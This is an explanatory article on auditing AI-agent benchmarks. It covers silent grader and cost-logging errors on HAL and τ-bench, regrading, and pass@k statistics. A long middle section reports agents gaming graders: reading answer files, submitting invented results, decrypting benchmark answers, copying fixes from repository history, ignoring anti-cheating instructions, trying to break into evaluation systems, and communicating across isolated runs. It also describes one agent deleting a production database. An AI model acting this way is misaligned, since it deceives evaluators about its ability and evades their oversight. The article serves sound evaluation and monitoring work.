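A published score can be wrong even if the grader is sound. Other software controls when the grader runs, records the agent's actions, adds up the cost and stores the results, and a mistake in any step usually produces a number that looks normal. For example, if the grader never runs, the software usually stores a zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt. Mistakes can also raise scores. *Position* (2026) describes a system that recorded every failed script as a success because two of its components interpreted the same data differently.

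Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards for mistakes of this kind, the τ²-bench leaderboard and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers at Princeton University run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe how they built one shared system for nine benchmarks, partly to get rid of common bugs. They also published the logs of 21,730 runs. Liu recalculated the results from files both projects had released, without running any agents.

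### Runs that never reached the grader

HAL tested models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to this benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for many kinds of task. Liu compared them on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models that HAL had run with both, Tool-Calling's success rate was 13 percentage points higher, and it was higher for eight of the nine. A reader could easily have concluded that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly reduces accuracy.

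But the grader had skipped about half of the Generalist's runs:

1. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker.
2. The Generalist finishes its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop marker.
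4. Nothing further happens, so τ-bench never compares the final database with the correct one.
5. HAL stores a zero for the run, as it would for a failure.

The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's runs and 51% of the Generalist agent's. The ungraded runs had not hit a step limit, since half of them had nine or fewer actions.

Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's actions in the τ-bench environment and applying the benchmark's usual rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap disappeared. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed on the 41 tasks.

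| Model | Tool-Calling, all runs graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |

Tool-Calling still leads with seven models, but by three points or less with five of them. Each Generalist figure comes from only 40 to 82 runs, so leads that small are weak evidence that Tool-Calling is better.

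To check the method, Liu also replayed runs that τ-bench had originally graded. The two verdicts matched for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were runs that τ-bench had passed but the replay marked as failed, so the 43% figure may be slightly too low.

The corrected scores are also affected by τ-bench's own flaws. Most of the gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. That smaller gain is better evidence that HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures, because all 23 newly passing runs contain the required change. According to HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions.

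The two scaffolds have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's rules in the prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read them. The tie therefore also doesn't prove that agents can use a general-purpose scaffold without losing performance.

### Costs counted twice

HAL lists each agent's cost next to its accuracy, so that readers can find a cheap agent that does well. It overstated many of these costs by counting the same tokens twice. A scaffold often calls a model through a wrapper library, which calls the model provider's software. HAL's logging tool recorded both calls, with the same response and token count, and HAL added the two records together. Liu examined 134 evaluations, each covering one agent's runs on a whole benchmark. The token count was exactly twice the correct number in 70 of them and correct in 46.

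HAL's cost error depended on the scaffold and the model provider, so it could change how agents ranked by cost, which doubling every cost would not have done. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, HAL reported the right cost for all ten evaluations with one scaffold, but about double the right cost for most of those with the other two. The first scaffold therefore looked much cheaper relative to the others than it was.

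The wrong figures were also plausible. HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 with Tool-Calling and high reasoning effort at $149.98, but counting each call once gives $74.99. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* table listed four other Claude Opus entries between $140 and $181, so $149.98 did not stand out.

### Actions the agent never took

τ-bench's grader replays the reference actions through the same function that carries out the agent's actions, and that function adds every action to a single list. HAL then saved the list as the actions the agent had taken. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had not called a single tool, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

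Anyone who counts actions in these records, trains a model on them or compares the routes that two runs took is partly using the grader's actions. Cutting off the end of each record doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reference actions are sometimes in the middle. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran at that point and HAL added the closing message afterward. In the first version of the audit, Liu looked for the reference actions only at the end and missed 73 graded runs. Liu corrected the error in November 2026. The final version compares each record with the tool calls in the model's raw output.

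The same grading function caused a larger error in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026). Chen's software graded 4,320 τ-bench runs after they had ended, when τ-bench had usually already graded them and left the database in the state that the reference solution produces. The second grading therefore compared the reference solution with itself, and nearly every run passed. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

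The correction also affected which model looked best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus had been level at about 98%, but afterward DeepSeek was 9 points behind. τ-bench's own software, which the function was written for, avoids the error because it keeps the first verdict and, unlike Chen's program, doesn't read the database again.

### Grading old runs again

Developers can apply an improved grader to saved trajectories without paying for new runs. Liu regraded public τ²-bench trajectories with several versions of the benchmark's software, and the results changed in three ways.

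Version 1.0.1 corrected grading errors in the banking tasks. The developers published both the old and new scores and announced that the two were not comparable. No pass became a failure in the runs Liu re-graded, but the correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among the leaderboard's 17 entries.

The airline tasks changed with less warning. Version 1.0.0 altered the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, and its changelog listed the alterations but not the fact that scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

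In telecom, the re-grading program had a bug. Some saved runs came from the version of the tasks without a customer, in which the agent controls the phone itself. The program identified this version by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, so every recorded action on the phone failed. The program printed warnings but still calculated a score from the unrepaired phone. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. Another file, in which the agent had the expected name, kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

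Re-grading also can't show the effect of changing a task's instructions or time limit, which requires new runs because the agent might have acted differently. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The overall ranking stayed similar, but scores changed by up to 12 points and agents' ranks by up to three places.

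### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. In the notices, they warn that the costs are too high by varying amounts, and that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. They also tell users to remove the reference actions before studying what an agent did.

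By November 3, the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the stored records. A notice on a website doesn't help someone who has already downloaded the records or copied a score into a paper. Liu recommends including a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset itself. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports by then either, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

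### Checks to run before computing a score

A tester can start by running the complete evaluation software on the reference solution and on a run in which the agent does nothing. Chen's tests include both, and also require that grading a run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged. When Chen planted defects in three graders, the tests caught 54 of the 57 that clearly changed the grader's behavior. All three misses involved a grader that hid its own crashes, so testers should look for crashes separately. They should also repeat the tests with every new scaffold, because a correct run through the Generalist that ended with a closing message would have exposed HAL's problem.

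The next check is the *graded fraction*, the number of runs that reached the grader divided by the number planned. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls this "evaluation coverage" and reports 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 runs) for its additional experiments. Such reporting is rare. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found none that reported failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

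If a leaderboard counts ungraded runs as failures, its published success rate $s$ and graded fraction $g$ give limits for the rate $\theta$ it would have found by grading everything:

$$s \le \theta \le s + (1-g).$$

For the Generalist, $s = 0.30$ and $g = 0.51$, so the rate could be from 30% to 79%. Leaving out the ungraded runs would give $0.30/0.51$, or about 59%, which is also far from the 43% Liu found. The runs that reached the grader were not a random sample, so the tester has to grade the others or run them again.

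Some runs fail before producing anything to grade, and testers need to decide how to count them before seeing the results. *From Evidence to Action* leaves a run unscored if the infrastructure failed, but counts it as a failure if the agent made an invalid call or used up its budget. This choice can affect comparisons. Masters and colleagues compared two scaffolds using GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and 13.3 points when they were excluded.

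The log should show whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took each action. The grader should work in its own copy of the environment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's inputs and decisions as well. This makes it easier to find scoring bugs, such as one that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on HCAST, another agent benchmark, by 16%.

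To calculate costs, testers should add up only the top-level records, or count each response once by its identifier. The second method is safer if a top-level record can cover several model calls without storing their totals. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* warns about the same kind of double counting in a different logging tool. Liu suggests also publishing the ratio of the total from all records to the total from top-level ones, since a ratio of exactly two is easy to recognize as a bug. The corrected total still may not match the bill. HAL's costs don't include discounts for cached input, and Masters and colleagues found that two ways of counting cached tokens can differ by a factor of two for the same call.

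A score should also be reported with the exact versions of the grader and tasks. A label such as "latest" isn't enough, because it can later point to different software. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that none of eight agent benchmark papers gave an identifier that fixed the exact contents of the test environment. The time limit should be reported too. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4, and most of it disappeared when both had much more time.

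After re-grading, developers should publish the old and new verdicts for each task. The re-grading program should stop if too many replayed actions return something different from what the agent originally saw. This check would have caught the telecom bug. If two versions of a benchmark are too different to compare, their scores should be in separate tables, as they have been for τ²-bench since version 2.0.0.

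A benchmark can change even if its version stays the same. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair, 12 had problems because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed since release. Testers should therefore rerun the reference solutions before each new evaluation.

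## Finding runs that gamed the grader

Even when the grader and the software around it work as designed, an agent can pass without doing the task. For example, it may find the answer on a website or edit the program that checks its work. Raising the score this way is called *reward hacking*. Testers usually find it by reading the trajectories, so they first need to agree on what counts as reward hacking.

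### Deciding what counts

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) defines an exploit attempt in a way that two reviewers could apply to the same trajectory. The benchmark gives agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. A run contains an exploit attempt if the agent pursued the score without doing the intended work and its commands show that purpose. In two runs, for example, an agent tried to guess the random seeds behind the hidden test data, though the engineering didn't require knowing the seeds.

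Reviewers can use the agent's written reasoning as supporting evidence, but they don't need it to count a run as gaming the grader. Models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal, so requiring an admission would favor those that reveal least. An attempt still counts if something blocked it or the agent later undid it. Reusing public methods and code is allowed and doesn't count as gaming.

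Cole and colleagues record ambiguous behavior separately, including false claims of success, searches for the benchmark's own solutions, and unclear cases of exploiting loosely written instructions. They also left out 11 borderline runs, such as ones where the agent measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program, and published the list so that others can judge. The least clear cases they counted were ten runs on a task that asks for a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into 3D models, where the submitted programs returned stored copies of public examples. Without those ten runs, the total falls from 38 to 28.

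A run that meets this definition is a *gamed run*. It is a *gamed pass* if the grader also marks it as successful.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a rule-based definition of cheating. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. This definition works well when the rules are written down, but reviewers may disagree about an action that the instructions don't mention.

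### Reviewing the trajectories

Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 trajectories. For every run counted as gamed, people then checked the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. This keeps the human work manageable, but nobody corrects the score of a gamed run that the models miss.

Long trajectories make such misses more likely. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs for the security company Dreadnode. They gave 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string called a flag. Their judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did well on short trajectories but overlooked cheating in some with more than 100 messages. The average run had about 111. They therefore ended up with four stages:

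1. The judge model reads the whole trajectory and labels any cheating.
2. A program searches for suspicious commands and phrases, such as a web search that names the hacking contest the challenge came from.
3. The judge looks again at anything that only the program flagged.
4. A person settles the remaining disagreements and spot-checks the less certain verdicts.

The program deliberately marks too much as suspicious, because the same command can appear in legitimate runs and in ones that gamed the grader. The agent is supposed to read a flag file on the target system, not search its own machine for the flag.

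Testers should also check some of the runs that nothing flagged. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used fixed rules to detect exploits in the logs, then read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs was gamed. But finding none in 50 is consistent with a gaming rate of nearly 6% among unflagged runs. At that rate, if the rules flagged 50 of 1,000 runs, about 55 of the other 950 could be gamed. Testers who expect gaming to be rare therefore need a much larger sample of unflagged runs.

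AISI tested its monitoring model on known examples of cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds. When AISI asked the agents, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit runs, so a reviewer who looked only for explicit rationales would have missed more than a quarter of those runs.

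Hidden tests may add little to a good review of the runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers. A judge model detected the clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

### Reporting scores with and without gamed runs

Suppose an agent makes $N$ runs, of which $S$ are clean passes and $C$ are gamed passes. A tester should report both

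$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{S + C}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{clean pass rate} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents no instruction about cheating in 506 runs. The agents passed 210 of these runs (41.5%), 132 of them cleanly (26.1% of all runs) and 78 by gaming the grader. GPT-5.4 passed ten of its 23 challenges, but only two of them cleanly.

The clean pass rate can understate an agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes and 11 gamed ones. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it had 20 clean passes and no gamed ones. They also counted a pass as gamed if the agent had searched for a published solution at any point, even if the search didn't help. The best response to a gamed run is to close the loophole and run the task again.

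If evaluators don't replace gamed runs with new ones, how they treat the gamed runs can determine the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Dropping the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, according to R&D World, but the interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

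In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues set eight scores to zero. This made almost no difference, as no model's average fell by more than 0.13 points. They also published the original scores.

### How often agents game the grader

Thaman's benchmark gives agents ordinary office and engineering tasks in which shortcuts are available. In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a large log, but OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. In another, the agent has to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty file in place of the model.

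*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) deliberately plants shortcuts in the tasks. Its agents play text games such as Wordle and can also browse a small set of files. One file may hold the solution, and another may reveal a bug in the game. The software records a hack when the agent opens the solution or exploits the bug, so it needs no judge model. It can detect only planted hacks, and it records a hack even if the agent opened the solution file out of curiosity.

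The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest.

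| Source | Models | What counts | Lowest and highest rate for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | 14 | Commands that pursue the score without the intended work | 0% and 5.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction about cheating | 22 | Searching for a published solution or probing the test's own files | 0% and 65.2% |
| Thaman | 13 | Six kinds of exploit, detected from logs | 0% and 13.9% |
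| Roth and colleagues | 12 | Using a planted hack at least once in three games | 8.5% and 28.5% |
| Gray Swan | 20 | Cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% and 62.8% |

These rates can't be compared across tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 56.5% of its runs in Dreadnode's study and 8.5% of its three-game sequences in Roth's. In AISI's tests, its rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Dreadnode and AISI both used challenges with hidden flags, so even similar tasks can give very different rates.

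Some of the variation comes from definitions. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, nearly all the cheating was web searching, which the agents had not been told to avoid. Those runs show how far published solutions can inflate a score, but they are weak evidence that the models would break a rule. Cole and colleagues would have recorded an unsuccessful search for solutions separately. Gray Swan's definition is broader in another way, because it includes harmful actions that have little to do with finding answers or changing a grader. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

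How often an agent cheats also depends on the opportunities it has. In Roth's games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of its sequences. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more as the games got harder, so a difficult benchmark may produce a higher rate from the same agent. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others.

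Audits of the same benchmark can disagree for similar reasons. On Cybench, one earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs, while Dreadnode found it in 37.1% of passes in its runs without an instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their wider definition of cheating and partly to other testers' standard instructions, which may already have discouraged it.

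Comparisons within one test are more useful. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained mainly on examples, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Their training also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how much it cheated.

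### Answers online and in repository history

An agent with web access may come across a page with a task's solution during an ordinary search. The agent hasn't gamed the run, but its pass is weak evidence that it could have solved the task itself. Testers should record such contaminated runs separately and repeat them without access to the page. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which search agents found the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions.

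Encrypting the answers helps only if the agent can't also find the key. In 2026, Anthropic investigated its own results on BrowseComp, the web-search test, whose answers are published in encrypted form. On two questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. On some others, it came across leaked answers while searching normally.

In programming tasks, an agent can copy the original fix from the repository's version history if the history includes it. Kouremetis and colleagues report that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro to such copying. Evaluators can prevent it by deleting everything later than the starting code from the history.

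For new tasks, testers can let agents search an old copy of the web. Cole and colleagues used a copy dated October 1, 2026, from before they released their tasks, and searches for the benchmark's solutions found nothing. However, in a check of 600 search sessions, four returned material that was newer than the date limit or impossible to date. This method also can't protect a benchmark whose answers were online before the copy was made, or remove what a model learned in training.

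Turning off search altogether may have little effect on scores. Five models did the OWE-Bench tasks with and without it, and their average score differed by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. This isn't an option on BrowseComp, where the task is to search.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tested two instructions. In the standard one, they told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag online or in the test's own files. In the severe one, they listed forbidden actions in more detail, said the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

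| Instruction | Runs with cheating | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Both instructions reduced cheating and raised the clean pass rate, presumably because some agents that would have looked up a solution now worked one out. They take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out of a test of ability. But eight models still had gamed passes under the severe instruction, and Grok 4.20 cheated in 43.5% of its runs. In seven runs, the agent referred to the instruction in its reasoning and then broke it.

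The instructions also worked better against some methods of cheating than others. Under the severe instruction, the number of runs in which the agent cheated by searching the web fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which it probed its own machine or the test's files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't done this before did it under the severe instruction. The overall drop in cheating is convincing, but small changes for a single model are not, because each model attempted each challenge only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges out of 23.

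Roth and colleagues also found that forbidding hacks made them less common but did not eliminate them. Telling an agent that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this pressure.

An instruction can list only the shortcuts its author has thought of. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted hacks in command-line tasks to test whether a prompt also prevents hacks it doesn't mention. Testers should publish the exact wording of their prompt and keep it the same for every agent, since it can change both the score and the cheating rate.

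### Removing access and monitoring

Removing a shortcut is more reliable than forbidding it. Simple changes to Thaman's environments cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In the log task, removing the folder with the grader's file was enough to make o3 solve the problem honestly.

In OWE-Bench, a separate machine without internet access grades the work using its own clean copy of the checking code. Some agents tried to tamper with the grading, but none raised its score that way. The few exploits that earned any credit targeted the tasks rather than the grading, mostly by returning stored examples. Other exploits failed on hidden test cases. For example, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for the functions in the public examples in seven runs, and all seven submissions failed the hidden checks.

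The separation has to withstand a deliberate attack. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it caused no damage but could have succeeded against weaker defenses. Checking that every task has a solution also removes one reason for an agent to attack the evaluation systems.

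Testers still need to monitor runs, because they can't remove every shortcut in advance. A review after the run can correct the score but can't undo damage outside the test, so if an agent has internet access or powerful tools, the tester should also monitor it while it works and be able to stop it. AISI warns that reviews and monitoring models may become less effective as agents improve.

### Keeping runs separate

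Evaluators also need to isolate agents from one another. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated during a cybersecurity test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and that rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this.

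If eight agents attempt the same task and one posts the answer where the others can read it, the tester may record eight passes, even though seven of them show only that an agent can copy. The runs are independent evidence only if nothing that happens in one can affect another.

A single agent can cause the same problem if it remembers earlier attempts. Roth and colleagues had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row without clearing their memory. Many took several games to find the hidden solution, but once an agent had used it, it almost always did so again. The ten games are therefore not independent, so Roth and colleagues count the whole sequence as one result when they calculate how often agents hack.

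Each run should start with an empty memory and a new copy of the environment. Runs shouldn't share storage, accounts or any network connection through which agents could leave messages. Testers should check the logs for contact between runs, and if they find any, repeat those runs separately or count the whole group as one run.

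## Turning graded runs into accuracy figures

The same verdicts on a set of runs can produce very different scores. Agent A succeeded in six of its eight attempts at the spray-bottle chore. A tester could truthfully report 75%, 96% or 21% for those runs, because each figure measures something different.

### Four measures

The *success rate* is the share of runs that pass, and it estimates how likely a single attempt is to work. If a benchmark has many tasks, the tester calculates the rate for each task and then averages the rates, so that each task counts equally however many runs it had. A tester who has found gamed passes should calculate this and every other measure with and without them.

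*Success within T turns* is the share of runs that pass in at most $T$ turns. It is useful when someone will wait or pay for only a limited number of turns. MINT reports it for limits of one to five turns.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, which matters to users who can keep the best of several tries. Users who depend on every run need *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. With $k = 1$, both equal the success rate. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds a turn limit to pass@k, defining PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds within $T$ turns.

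### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes $n$ runs at a task and $c$ of them succeed. To estimate either measure, imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ runs at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, of which $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ only successes. So

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

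The first formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Yao and colleagues added the second in τ-bench.

Agent A succeeded in $c = 6$ of its $n = 8$ runs. The eight runs form 28 pairs. Only one pair contains both failures, so pass@2 is 27/28. Fifteen pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28. Of the 70 possible sets of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70.

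| | Agent A (6 of 8) | Agent B (8 of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| pass@2 | 0.964 | 1 |
| pass^2 | 0.536 | 1 |
| pass^4 | 0.214 | 1 |

Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$, instead of using the formula, gives too high a value for pass^k. For agent A's pass^4, it gives $0.75^4 = 0.316$. To see why this is too high, consider an agent that succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25. Over two runs, its observed success rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the squares of these rates average 0.375. The formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages exactly 0.25. Using the observed success rate in place of the formula also makes pass@k too low.

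Another mistake is to put something other than runs into the formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes software that used the number of unit tests for $n$ and the number that passed for $c$. An agent that submitted only one program, which failed the task by passing just 4 of 10 tests, got a pass@5 of 0.976.

Agent B's perfect scores are also uncertain, because an agent with a true success rate of 69% would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. These runs don't establish that B is better than A either. If the two failures had been distributed at random among the 16 runs, the same agent would have had both 47% of the time.

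### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose agent C always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while agent D solves every task half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |
| pass^4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

For D, each task has a pass^4 of $0.5^4$ and a pass@4 of $1 - 0.5^4$. For C, every task scores either 1 or 0 on both measures. A tester has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging, because starting from the overall 50% would give D's figures for both agents.

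Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on each task. C scores 1 and D scores 0. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

Real agents fall between C and D. In the 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that introduced pass^k, GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from about 61% at k = 1 to about 25% at k = 8. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only $0.61^8$, or about 2%, so it must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

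Newer agents still have this problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 runs at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, but it solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

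The choice of measure can change a ranking. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest success rate of 11 models (28%) but tied for third on pass^8 (18%). Kimi K3's success rate was one point higher, but its pass^8 was zero. In one comparison on 25 banking tasks from *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model solved more tasks at least once in eight runs than a Claude Opus model did (76% versus 68%), but it solved no task in all eight runs, while Opus solved 24% of them every time.

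Reporting several measures can also show what training has changed. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on Li and colleagues' benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, found that its pass@20 barely changed. The model mostly became more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

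### When pass@k is fair

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of $k$ runs succeeds, so it is fair only if someone can tell which run succeeded. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes, but someone who asks a factual question eight times may get several different answers and have no way to choose. For an agent that is right 1% of the time, pass@100 is 63%, but an answer picked at random from the hundred is still right only 1% of the time. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when the right one is that rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared a perfect checker with majority voting and with a model trained to score answers, and found that voting and the scoring model didn't always improve as much as the perfect checker as the number of samples grew.

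An imperfect checker helps less than pass@k suggests. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. A user who keeps trying until the checker accepts something will get a correct solution with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 71\%,$$

however many attempts the user allows. If the agent solves the task only 2% of the time, the figure is 17%. Extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted solutions is wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated that if accepting a wrong solution costs ten times what a right one is worth, the best number of attempts for almost every model it studied was zero.

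Pass@k also misleads when a failed attempt does lasting damage. Each test run starts in a new copy of the environment, but in real use a second attempt starts from whatever the first one left behind. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of an AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that deleted the database in seven test runs and succeeded in the eighth would have a pass@8 of 1. For tasks that are hard to undo, such as customer service and payments, testers should report the success rate and pass^k first.

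### Error bars

A benchmark's tasks are usually a sample of the tasks a tester cares about, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the *standard error*, which estimates how much a score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. For a success rate $p$ on $M$ tasks with one run each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}},$$

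and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points, so the interval is about ±14 points, from 46% to 74%. With 500 tasks it would be about ±4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

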